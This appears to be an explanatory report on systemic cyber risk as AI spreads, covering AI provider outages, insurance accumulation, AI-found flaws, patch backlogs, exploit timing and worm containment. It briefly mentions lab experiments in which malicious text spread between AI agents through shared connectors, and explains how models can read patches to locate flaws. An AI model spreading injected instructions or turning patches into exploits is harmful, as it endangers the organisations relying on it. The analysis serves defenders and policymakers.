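In the clearest example so far, every customer of an AI model lost access at once, without any attack or fault. Laux and colleagues describe how Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 and withdrew it three days later under pressure from the US government. The model returned on July 1 with new safeguards. Even customers with good security records lost access. But few organisations could have come to depend on the model in three days, so the episode is weak evidence of how much harm losing an established model would cause.

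That cost depends on what companies use the model for. Suppose 1,000 insured companies use one model, and an outage costs $200,000 a day for each company that can't work without it. The outage costs $10 million a day if 5% of them can't, and $120 million a day if 60% can't. Laux and colleagues point out that insurers can often detect from outside that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. Questionnaires help only a little because the answers soon go out of date.

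Agent platforms add more shared parts, such as the connectors that link an agent to email or company databases. A flaw in a popular connector could give an attacker access to every organisation that uses it. The evidence for this risk is mostly laboratory experiments, including some in which malicious text spread between agents, and flaws that developers fixed before anyone reported wide harm.

### A signature standard that failed before anyone used it

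Cryptographic standards may be the most widely shared technology. A digital signature proves which organisation a message or software update came from. If attackers could forge signatures under a common standard, they could make malicious updates look genuine in every product that relied on it. Each product would have to switch to a different signature scheme, so a single patch wouldn't be enough.

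HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

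Halving the key strength cuts the work needed for an attack by far more than half. A scheme designed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack caused no losses. If the same weakness had been found after ten years of use, organisations around the world would have had to replace HAWK while attackers tried to exploit it. AI therefore probably prevented a future accumulation of losses. However, expert review had missed a serious weakness that a model found in less than three days of work. An attacker who found a similar weakness in a standard already in use would have good reason to keep it secret.

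### Is AI itself a single point of failure?

Guy Carpenter analysts argued in 2025 that AI wasn't a single point of failure, and the two modelling companies they consulted, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed. Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter explained that companies weren't using AI widely enough, or depending on it for enough of their revenue, for its failure to cause a catastrophe. That conclusion depended on how companies used AI at the time, so it could become outdated even if it was right then.

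CyberCube's position had changed by 2026. Insurance Times (2026) reported on April 13 that the company had criticised insurers for treating AI as a multiplier of existing threats rather than a separate class of risk. CyberCube warned that dependence on a few dominant providers creates "shared points of exposure across insureds". In September, Laux and colleagues listed AI as a single point of failure and wrote that thousands of organisations now depend on a handful of models.

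They divide AI losses into six kinds of event:

- legal disputes over how developers build and train models
- wrong information that a person then acts on
- bad decisions by an AI system acting on its own
- physical harm
- attacks that use AI or target it
- failures in the AI supply chain

Several of these could affect many organisations at once, but the supply-chain group, which includes outages, compromised models and flawed connectors, is the most clearly systemic. Laux and colleagues give only one real incident for this group, Anthropic's withdrawal of its models.

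Their example of an AI-assisted attack fits Guy Carpenter's older view better. In early 2026, AI let one unsophisticated attacker compromise more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries by guessing weak passwords. The attack didn't require a flaw in the devices or a failure at an AI provider, and stronger passwords would have protected the victims.

The main changes since 2025 are in how many organisations use AI and what the models can do. There is still no public record of a large insured loss caused by the failure of an AI provider. CyberCube presents its report as a framework for quantifying AI risk, but the report gives no probabilities or dollar losses for its scenarios. CyberCube sells risk models, so it has a commercial interest in convincing insurers that they need a new one.

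One AI failure could also trigger several kinds of insurance. Laux and colleagues include a grid of their six kinds of event and 11 types of policy. Hinton (2026) points out in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* that they leave every square blank because coverage depends on each insurer's wording. If a faulty model gives bad advice at many firms, clients might claim against professional liability policies and shareholders against directors' policies, while the firms claim for lost business under cyber policies. An insurer that sells all three may believe it has spread its risk even though all three are exposed to the same model.

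The Swiss Re study goes further and argues that extreme cyber accumulation exceeds what private insurers can bear "by definition". This is partly circular, since an event that private capital could cover wouldn't count as extreme. A loss threshold would be more useful, but the summary gives none. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of worst-case versions of WannaCry or NotPetya at about $100 billion, but private insurers' share would depend on how many victims had cover and how much their policies paid.

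Swiss Re wants to divide such losses into layers. Insurers and reinsurers, which insure other insurers, would pay up to some limit. Investors could take another layer by buying securities that lose value if a specified disaster happens, and governments would contribute public money. As one of the world's largest reinsurers, Swiss Re would benefit if governments took the largest losses. But its argument doesn't depend on its motives, because if a loss is too large for insurers to pay, selling more policies against it only adds claims they can't pay.

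### How financial authorities see the risk

Central banks worry more about whether people can still make payments and trade than about insurance claims. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, published in May 2026, says that AI's growing ability to find and exploit flaws has made it harder to protect banks and their suppliers. It describes how an attack on one institution could reduce trading, force asset sales and make depositors lose confidence. An attack on a supplier could affect many banks at once, and the damage would be worse if they had no other supplier to switch to.

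The Federal Reserve also reports a survey of market professionals, and press coverage has made much of the rising numbers:

| Survey | Named AI as a risk |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 30% |
| Spring 2026 | 50% |
| Autumn 2026 | 87% |

The first two figures come from Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026), and the last from 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. The Federal Reserve surveyed only 23 people in autumn 2025 and 20 in spring 2026, so the rise from 30% to 50% is a rise from about seven people naming AI to about ten. The percentages for autumn 2026 are also consistent with a sample of 23.

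In the Federal Reserve's account of the spring survey, respondents' concerns about AI were mostly about share prices, debt-funded investment and jobs rather than hacking. By the autumn, respondents were also naming AI-driven cyberattacks, and 43% listed cyberattacks as a separate risk. *美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026) adds that cyberattacks were among the risks whose mentions had risen most since the spring, and among those that respondents thought could have the most severe consequences. But respondents were asked which shocks would do the most harm if they happened, so the survey doesn't measure how likely they think an attack is.

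The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) also warns that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers increase the risk of disruption for companies and public authorities. In August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the international Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk was the most immediate threat to the global financial system. His argument, like the ECB's, rests on many institutions depending on the same few cloud and technology companies.

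In October, G7 finance ministers approved exercises in which officials will rehearse their response to AI-driven attacks on banks, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). Such exercises can reveal which decisions nobody has the authority to make, but their scenarios are invented, so they provide no evidence about how often these attacks are likely to happen.

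### Why did insurance prices keep falling?

Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* reports that cyber insurance rates have fallen for a fourth consecutive year, though we might expect them to rise if AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous. In October, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) noted that increasingly strong warnings from Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan, had not affected prices.

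The fall may have little to do with cyber risk. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that commercial insurance rates of all kinds fell in the third quarter, for the ninth quarter in a row. When insurers have plenty of capital and compete for customers, prices can fall even if the risk is rising. This probably explains much of the decline, but it doesn't explain why insurers would accept lower prices for cyber insurance in particular if they believed the danger had grown tenfold.

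Perhaps insurers don't believe it. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from Resilience, which sells cyber insurance, sets out to separate "AI hype" from reality and includes a section called "AI attacks: where are they?" Insurers see claims that outsiders don't, so their doubts deserve some weight. But claims lag behind break-ins and often don't record whether the attacker used AI.

Prices may also reflect ordinary years more than rare disasters. In the middle row of the worked example, the shared failure accounts for a tenth of expected claims but happens only once in 1,000 years. An insurer that based its price on recent experience would charge about 10% too little. If it then matched a competitor's lower price, it could still make a profit almost every year.

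Instead of raising prices, insurers can also respond to the danger by offering less cover to each customer, excluding certain causes of loss or refusing to expand. AM Best says that fear of an event like the PHP flaws has made cyber insurers reluctant to take on much more risk. Such limits could explain why prices are low despite serious concern, since an insurer can charge little for a policy that leaves the worst losses with the customer. Prices are also a poor guide to the losses of organisations without insurance. Swiss Re reports that the share of organisations with cyber insurance isn't growing, and Claims Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) describes small and medium-sized businesses as slow to buy it.

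The fall in cyber insurance prices may be nearly over. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that US insurers are paying out a growing share of their premiums in claims and that customers find further reductions harder to get. In November, Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reported that businesses were notifying the broker Marsh of more incidents. If an insurer's claims are half of its premiums, a 10% rise in claims and a 5% cut in prices would raise that share to 58%.

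Insurance prices would rise gradually if ordinary claims did, but a large shared failure could raise them suddenly, because it would use up insurers' capital and reveal how many of their customers depended on the same thing. Many organisations would then find out what adequate cover costs only after they had needed it.

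## Can AI-assisted repair close flaws before attackers use them?

A flaw in shared software is most dangerous while most organisations still run the unpatched version. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the harm they cause increasingly depends on how quickly people can write and install patches.

### From a report to an installed patch

| Step | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
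| Confirm the flaw | Reproduce it, discard duplicate reports | Judging how serious it is in practice |
| Tell the maintainer | Draft the report | Finding someone with time to read it |
| Write the patch | Often produce one within an hour | Finding the real cause |
| Test it | Run the existing tests | Checking behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| Release it | Prepare the new version | The maintainer's approval and release schedule |
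| Install it | Find the affected machines | Downtime, suppliers' contracts, equipment nobody supports |

Trail of Bits, a security company, repairs open-source software in partnership with OpenAI. Its paper *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the work has shifted towards the later steps. The company's engineers found that simple AI tools remove duplicate reports well, but that models rate every flaw as critical unless someone explains what the software is for and what its developers consider a threat. Only people who know the project can write that explanation, but they need to write it only once.

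AI helps least with installing repairs, because some obstacles remain however good the model is. A factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's permission before it changes the software on a scanner.

### How good are AI-written patches?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the final, in which the organisers hid 63 flaws in real software. Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 and patched 43, which is 68% of all the flaws and 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems patched 25%. Patches in the final took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

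*SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the competition, suggests that automatic tests let through many bad patches. For the analysis, researchers gave two AI repair tools the competition's flaws, along with an input that triggered each one. Experts then reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the software's own tests. They rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%).

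Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others blocked one way to reach the flaw but not another, or changed what the program did. One patch to an image library gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges.

These tools used models from early 2025, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes. The time experts spend checking may be harder to reduce. For one of the tools, the AI model cost about $120 and the expert review took a person-week. An incomplete patch can also be worse than a late one, because it draws attackers' attention to code that is still vulnerable while users believe they are safe.

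Google still has people check its AI-written patches. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source programs with huge numbers of unusual inputs and reports crashes. Maintainers of eligible C and C++ projects now receive a proposed patch with the report (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google's engineers review each patch first, at least while the service is in beta, because many maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more time to check than they saved.

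OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, looks for flaws and proposes repairs. In 30 days it scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). The number of resulting patches would be a better measure of whether the tool makes software safer.

### The backlog in open-source software

Project Glasswing provides the best public data on what happens after AI finds a flaw. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

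Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because it was still early in the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing a flaw.

The newer figures cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't comparable with the 75 out of 530. Anthropic's dashboard gave the same kind of count in May:

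| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month, while maintainers released about 100 patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later.

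Some of the backlog isn't dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so they may include false alarms, and maintainers decline to fix some real flaws because attackers can't normally reach them. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, which makes the backlog look larger than it is. However, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a discrepancy that suggests the number of patched flaws may be overstated. In September, the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, which may explain part of the difference.

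Repair goes much faster when companies fix their own code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers have patched about three Glasswing flaws a day since May. Anthropic attributes much of the gap to companies not having to go through outside reports and volunteers. We don't know how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so the comparison is better evidence of how organisation affects repair speed than of how much safer the software became.

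Volunteer maintainers can also fix flaws quickly. When Trail of Bits privately reported eight problems in aiohttp, a popular Python library for web programs, the maintainers fixed all of them within hours. Trail of Bits sent patches with its reports, and in the first week maintainers accepted 37 of its 64 proposed changes across 19 projects. But it had cleared dozens of engineers' schedules to do this, and the changes included new tests and features as well as security fixes.

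Without such help, a project can receive more reports of flaws than it can handle. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links the resulting backlogs to the closure of two programmes that handled such reports, one for curl and one at the security company HackerOne.

### How soon do attackers exploit a flaw?

Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives this average as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch was released.

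The average can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws only after a patch exists. For example, if they exploit 30 out of 100 flaws 60 days before the patch and the other 70 flaws 16 days after it, the average is about minus seven days. The average also covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws.

*State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) found that attackers had exploited 29% of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2025 list on or before the day they entered the main public catalogue, up from 23.6% in 2024. That day often isn't the day a flaw's patch appears. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the share exploited by that day fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

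So far, known exploitation has grown more slowly than the number of published flaws. The number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number newly known to have been exploited rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 of the newly published flaws within a month, in line with Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. But exploitation is often discovered much later, and these data end before the release of GPT-6 Cyber and the open-weight models that can turn patches into exploits.

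Attackers exploit flaws in the most attractive targets far sooner than the median. They were widely exploiting two flaws in the website software WordPress barely three days after their disclosure, according to a news item that Cisco Talos cites. They began exploiting the October 2026 PHP flaws four days before the fix. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time for a flaw to reach the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. That list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, which probably explains much of the difference between five days and VulnCheck's 80.

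### Why a patch helps attackers too

Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a patched program can see where the flaw was. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it, for example, the old version probably mishandled long messages.

This comparison used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which gave everyone else time to update. AI models can now do much of the work for every patch, including those for flaws that no human attacker would have bothered to study.

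People who find a flaw conventionally wait about 45 days after it is patched before publishing the details. This delay protects users only if the patch itself doesn't reveal those details. Some maintainers release a fix without saying that it concerns security, but many organisations use security announcements to decide which updates to install first. They may therefore install an unannounced fix later, while an attacker using a model to read every change to a popular project could still notice it.

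Patches also arrive in larger batches now, which gives attackers more to study. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks in spring 2026 contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own batches to keep growing.

### How long do machines stay unpatched?

Users have historically been slow to install patches. A study cited by Halstead and Righetti found that between 2008 and 2014, half of users installed a patch within 15 to 268 days and 90% within 129 to 799 days, depending on the software. Automatic updates have since made some software much faster to patch. Microsoft said in 2021 that 80% to 90% of Windows patches were in place after a month. That year, during attacks on its Exchange email software, owners patched 80% of servers in ten days and more than 92% in 23 days.

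Companies as a whole fix flaws more slowly, and they got worse in 2025. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, CyberScoop reports. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. The government now asks its agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days.

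Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells tools for managing repairs. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. After 28 days, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% had no prospect of repair soon. The median time to close a case stayed at nine days, so companies weren't working more slowly, but they had 527 million cases, compared with 69 million three years earlier. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. These figures all predate Mythos Preview.

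We can use these figures to estimate how much faster exploits matter. Suppose 9% of machines never get the patch and the others install it at a steady rate. If t is the number of days since the patch, the share of machines still open is

u(t) = 0.09 + 0.91e^(−kt).

For 35% to remain open after 28 days, k must be about 0.045 per day.

| Attack begins | Machines still open | If owners patch twice as fast |
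|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 89% | 79% |
| Day 14 | 58% | 35% |
| Day 28 | 35% | 16% |
| Day 60 | 15% | 9% |

WannaCry arrived about two months after the patch for the flaw it used. In this model, a worm that arrived three days after the patch would find almost six times as many vulnerable machines. Faster exploit writing can therefore make events more severe as well as more frequent, even if AI finds no new flaws. Patching twice as fast helps a lot against an attack that starts two weeks or a month after the patch, but very little against one that starts after three days.

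The model is only a rough guide. Qualys measures from the date a flaw joins the government's list, which may be some time after the patch is released, and its customers aren't typical of all computer owners. Home computers that update themselves would be patched much faster.

### When does the advantage pass to defenders?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that more investment in finding flaws can help attackers at first and defenders later. A simple version of the argument starts with a program that has n flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share p of them, independently, and s is the share of machines on which owners have installed the repairs. On an average machine, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

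np(1 − ps).

If everyone installs every repair (s = 1), the number of flaws attackers can use peaks when each side finds half of the program's flaws. When p is small, more searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed. Attackers have little left to use when p is large, because defenders have found nearly everything. The table shows the results for a program with 20 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All machines patched | 65% patched | None patched |
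|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 90% | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 7 | 20 |

When 65% of machines are patched, roughly the Qualys figure after 28 days, defenders regain little of the advantage however good their search becomes. Once both sides are good at finding flaws, installing patches therefore matters more than searching better. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might cause them to, defenders do better, but only on patched machines.

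In the models Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson present in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), tools that write exploits help attackers more than tools that write patches help defenders. But installing patches faster could matter more than either kind of tool.

Halstead and Righetti think AI helps attackers write better exploits and defenders write better patches, but can do less to shorten the delay before users install a patch. They therefore expect a more capable model to raise the risk of worms for between two weeks and three months after its release, unless policymakers speed up installation. Defenders might start to benefit after six to 12 months, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older software. Major attacks could also push organisations to improve their security, as the worms of the early 2000s did.

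Carlini and colleagues expect the same order of events. They compare AI models to the first tools that tested programs with random inputs, which also worried people because attackers could use them, but which ended up helping defenders more. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because those tools only found crashes, while a model can also write the exploit.

This forecast works best for a single improvement followed by a pause, but GPT-6 Cyber appeared seven months after Mythos Preview. If a much better model arrives every six months or so and each one raises the risk for up to three months, defenders could spend up to half their time in a dangerous period. The benefit from checked software would still build up, so each period might be less dangerous than the last. Halstead and Righetti call the long-term effect ambiguous, partly because it depends on how much new software people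 write.

### Devices that nobody updates

Some machines never reach the period in which defenders benefit, because their manufacturers have stopped releasing patches or gone out of business, or because their owners don't know the machines contain software. For these machines s is zero, as in the last column of the table, and every improvement in the search for flaws helps only attackers.

Replacing devices is also slow. If owners replace 10% of today's devices each year, 70% will still be in use after three years. By then, attackers may have had several generations of better models.

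Many of these devices are cheap, like the TV boxes in the Kimwolf network, and matter for systemic events mostly because attackers can use millions of them together. Edge devices such as company routers are more dangerous individually because an attacker who controls one may be able to reach everything on the network behind it. Google Cloud says edge devices typically lack the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. In the first half of 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a directive on edge devices that their makers no longer support.

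When a patch isn't available, the owner can disconnect the device or restrict access to it. Because of a security threat, the software company Progress recently told customers of its file-sharing product ShareFile to shut down the servers they ran themselves. Customers who used only the cloud version didn't have to do anything. A cloud provider can repair its service for everyone at once, so installation is almost instant, but the customers then share a single point of failure.

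### Preventing flaws in the first place

Developers can avoid much of this race by removing whole types of flaw before release. Many serious flaws are memory errors, which languages such as C and C++ allow but others, such as Rust, mostly prevent. Rewriting an old program in a safer language used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI agents that can write and test large amounts of code make it more practical. CodeMender can already rewrite code to remove whole types of flaw.

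Memory errors made up roughly 70% of the flaws that Anthropic's dashboard listed with public catalogue entries in November. Their share of all flaws is probably lower, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated on them. The other listed flaws are mistakes that a safer language wouldn't prevent, such as skipping a login check. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The library failed to check certificates properly, and a faithful translation into Rust would have copied the mistake.

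Memory-safe languages also leave some gaps. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that keeps different customers' work separate on cloud servers, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. Code that controls hardware has to switch off some of the language's protections, and the error was in a section where they were off. The model couldn't turn the error into a working exploit.

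Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test tries only some inputs. It used to be extremely slow; verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it found.

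A proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it assumes. For one of the 123 libraries, written for a type of processor called RISC-V, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or other kinds of mistake, such as giving the wrong person access. An error in the hardware or in the tools that translate the code could also undermine it. If developers change the code, they have to check the proof again and may have to rewrite it.

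Even with these limits, proofs avoid some of the weaknesses of patching. If a correct proof has ruled out a flaw, attackers can't find it even with a better model. If the proof covers unreleased code, attackers also have no patch to study. But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use, and people who run older versions gain nothing until they update.

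## What stops an attack from growing once it has begun?

Patches, correctness proofs and safer programming languages make events less frequent by preventing attacks, but they do little to contain an attack that gets through. Limiting losses requires measures that work after an attack has started, such as barriers between networks, quick detection, isolation of infected machines, good backups and staff who can work without computers.

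Pain and Romanosky, who wrote their report for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance companies, picture the harm to one firm as a triangle. Output drops when the incident happens, then climbs back as the firm recovers. If output falls by a share d and recovers steadily over T days, the firm loses

½ × d × T

days of normal output. A firm that loses 60% of its output and takes 20 days to recover loses six days' worth. If it halves both the drop and the recovery time, it loses a day and a half.

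### How much is an hour worth?

Early in an outbreak that doubles every 1.2 hours, as WannaCry did, stopping the worm 1.2 hours sooner halves the number of infected machines. Stopping it 2.4 hours sooner leaves a quarter as many infected, and stopping it 12 hours sooner leaves about a thousandth as many.

The benefit shrinks once the worm starts to run out of machines to infect. The table uses the S-curve for a WannaCry with no kill switch and 400 million vulnerable machines. Hour zero is when the real worm had infected 230,000 machines.

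| Defenders stop the worm after | Infected machines | If they act 2.4 hours sooner | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 22 million | 6 million | 26% |
| 13 hours | 205 million | 83 million | 41% |
| 18 hours | 380 million | 330 million | 87% |

Responding quickly matters much less against a slow worm. The Toronto researchers' AI worm doubled roughly every 30 hours, so acting 2.4 hours sooner would spare only about 5% of the machines it would otherwise infect, and defenders would have to act 60 hours sooner to cut infections to a quarter. People can probably organise a response to a worm like that, but much of the response to one like WannaCry has to be automatic.

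### Barriers, alarms and automatic isolation

Separating networks limits even an attack that nobody notices. If a company divides 10,000 computers into 20 equal sections, a worm that starts in one section and can't cross into the others can infect at most 500 computers.

However, the tools administrators use to manage a network often cross these barriers. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution through Group Policy, a Windows feature for changing settings on many machines at once. Attackers who control it can switch off security tools and distribute ransomware without breaking into each machine. Microsoft says its software stopped this attack before the ransomware went out. A network divided into sections can therefore still fail as a whole if one management system controls them all.

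Detection and isolation must be fast to contain an attack. NotPetya infected 70% of the Ukrainian Post Office's computers even though staff tried to shut them down after discovering the attack, according to a book that Halstead and Righetti cite. For a worm with WannaCry's early growth rate to die out, defenders would have to isolate infected machines within about an hour and three-quarters on average.

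Software can act that quickly, but to stop an outbreak it also has to cover nearly every machine. Suppose it isolates 90% of infected machines immediately and misses the other 10%. The worm keeps spreading, but its doubling time rises from 1.2 hours to 12, which gives people time to find the machines the software missed.

### How well does AI detect and contain attacks?

Most public figures on response times come from companies that sell the products. In a single case that it chose to publish, Microsoft reports that its Defender software isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first serious alert, taking 102 seconds to reach a decision and 26 to carry it out. The attack began before those 128 seconds. According to Microsoft's timeline, a user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first alert came at 09:23.

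Cybersecurity News repeats a claim that Microsoft's system halts ransomware in three minutes on average. It also describes an attack in early 2024 in which the system reacted within two minutes and saved more than 2,000 user devices from encryption. These figures don't show how many attacks the system missed.

Microsoft says it isolates devices only when its verdicts are at least 99% precise, meaning that no more than about one in 100 isolated machines is healthy. Precision doesn't measure the share of attacks the software catches. A system could isolate 99 infected machines and one healthy one while missing 1,000 other infected machines.

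Independent tests have measured how often AI models miss real attacks and how often they mistake false alarms for attacks, though on small samples. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested AI models on a set of 35 alerts. GPT-5 recognised all 30 false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 27 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini recognised 14. All three caught four of the five real attacks. In another set, with 50 false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every real attack and recognised 46 of the false alarms. Five attacks are too few to establish how often these models miss one, and current models are stronger.

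The value of such a model depends on how many alerts are real. *CORTEX* (2025) cites older studies in which nearly 99% of alerts were false and industry reports in which 40–45% were. The table shows what happens to 10,000 alerts if a model catches 80% of real attacks and dismisses 90% of false alarms.

| False alarms among all alerts | Real attacks passed on | False alarms passed on | Share of passed-on alerts that are real |
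|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 45% | 4,400 | 450 | 91% |

In the first case, the model still helps a human team by cutting the alerts they have to read from 10,000 to 1,070. But software that isolated a machine after each of those 1,070 alerts would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. To reach 99% precision while still catching 80% of attacks, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 12,000 harmless alerts. Automatic isolation therefore needs a much stricter threshold than an alarm for human staff, and a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks.

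Realistic tests of AI agents for this first sorting of alerts are also new. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) calls this use of agents largely underexplored. In its benchmark, an agent receives one alert and must search a live security-log system for evidence, as a human analyst would. Some earlier tests gave the model a selected recording of network traffic along with the alert.

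### Do organisations that use AI lose less?

The main evidence that AI reduces losses comes from IBM, which also sells security products. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes a survey of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than half said they used AI agents to detect and contain threats. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that organisations that used AI and automation extensively lost about $1.93 million less per breach than those that used neither, and found and contained breaches about 65 days faster.

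The survey can't show that the tools caused the difference, because organisations that buy them may also have larger security teams and better backups. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, while shorter ones cost $4.32 million, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. This $1.33 million gap is smaller than the reported saving, so faster response probably explains only part of that saving.

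In India, AI seems to have helped organisations identify breaches faster, but not contain them faster. IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* reports that organisations using AI and automation extensively took 175 days to identify a breach and another 81 to contain it. Organisations that used neither took 236 days to identify a breach and another 75 to contain it.

The survey's worldwide average time to find and contain a breach was 247 days. Most of these breaches were slow incidents at individual organisations, so the savings are weak evidence about whether AI could stop a worm that spreads within hours.

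### Backups, rebuilding and manual work

Isolating an infected machine stops it from harming others, but its owner still has to repair it. Recovery times vary considerably in Pain and Romanosky's examples.

| Incident | Interruption |
|---|---|
| Flood of traffic that overloads a website | Usually under 20 minutes |
| Amazon cloud outage, October 2025 | About 15 hours |
| Ransomware | 21 days on average |
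| Attack on Marks & Spencer, April 2025 | Six weeks for many online services, 15 for some |
| Email fraud or data theft | Little interruption, but weeks or months of extra work |

A slow recovery can be expensive. Jaguar Land Rover reported losing £50 million a week in production after an attack in 2025 and needed a £1.5 billion government-backed loan.

Backups shorten recovery only if the attacker can't reach them and the firm can trust what it restores. An attacker who has stolen administrators' credentials may be able to return after the machines have been cleaned. Microsoft says restoring trust in the system that controls logins takes additional steps, when staff are already under pressure.

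Manual work reduces the loss of output during repairs. If a warehouse can ship 40% of its orders using paper lists, it loses 60% of its output at first instead of all of it. Working this way requires printed records and people who know the procedure. Companies that hand routine work to AI agents may gradually lose both.

### Is cyber damage reversible?

*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) argues that cyber losses can't grow as large as losses from natural catastrophes because people can undo most of the damage. A cyberattack in 2015 cut power to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week and destroyed over 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers, which crews had to replace.

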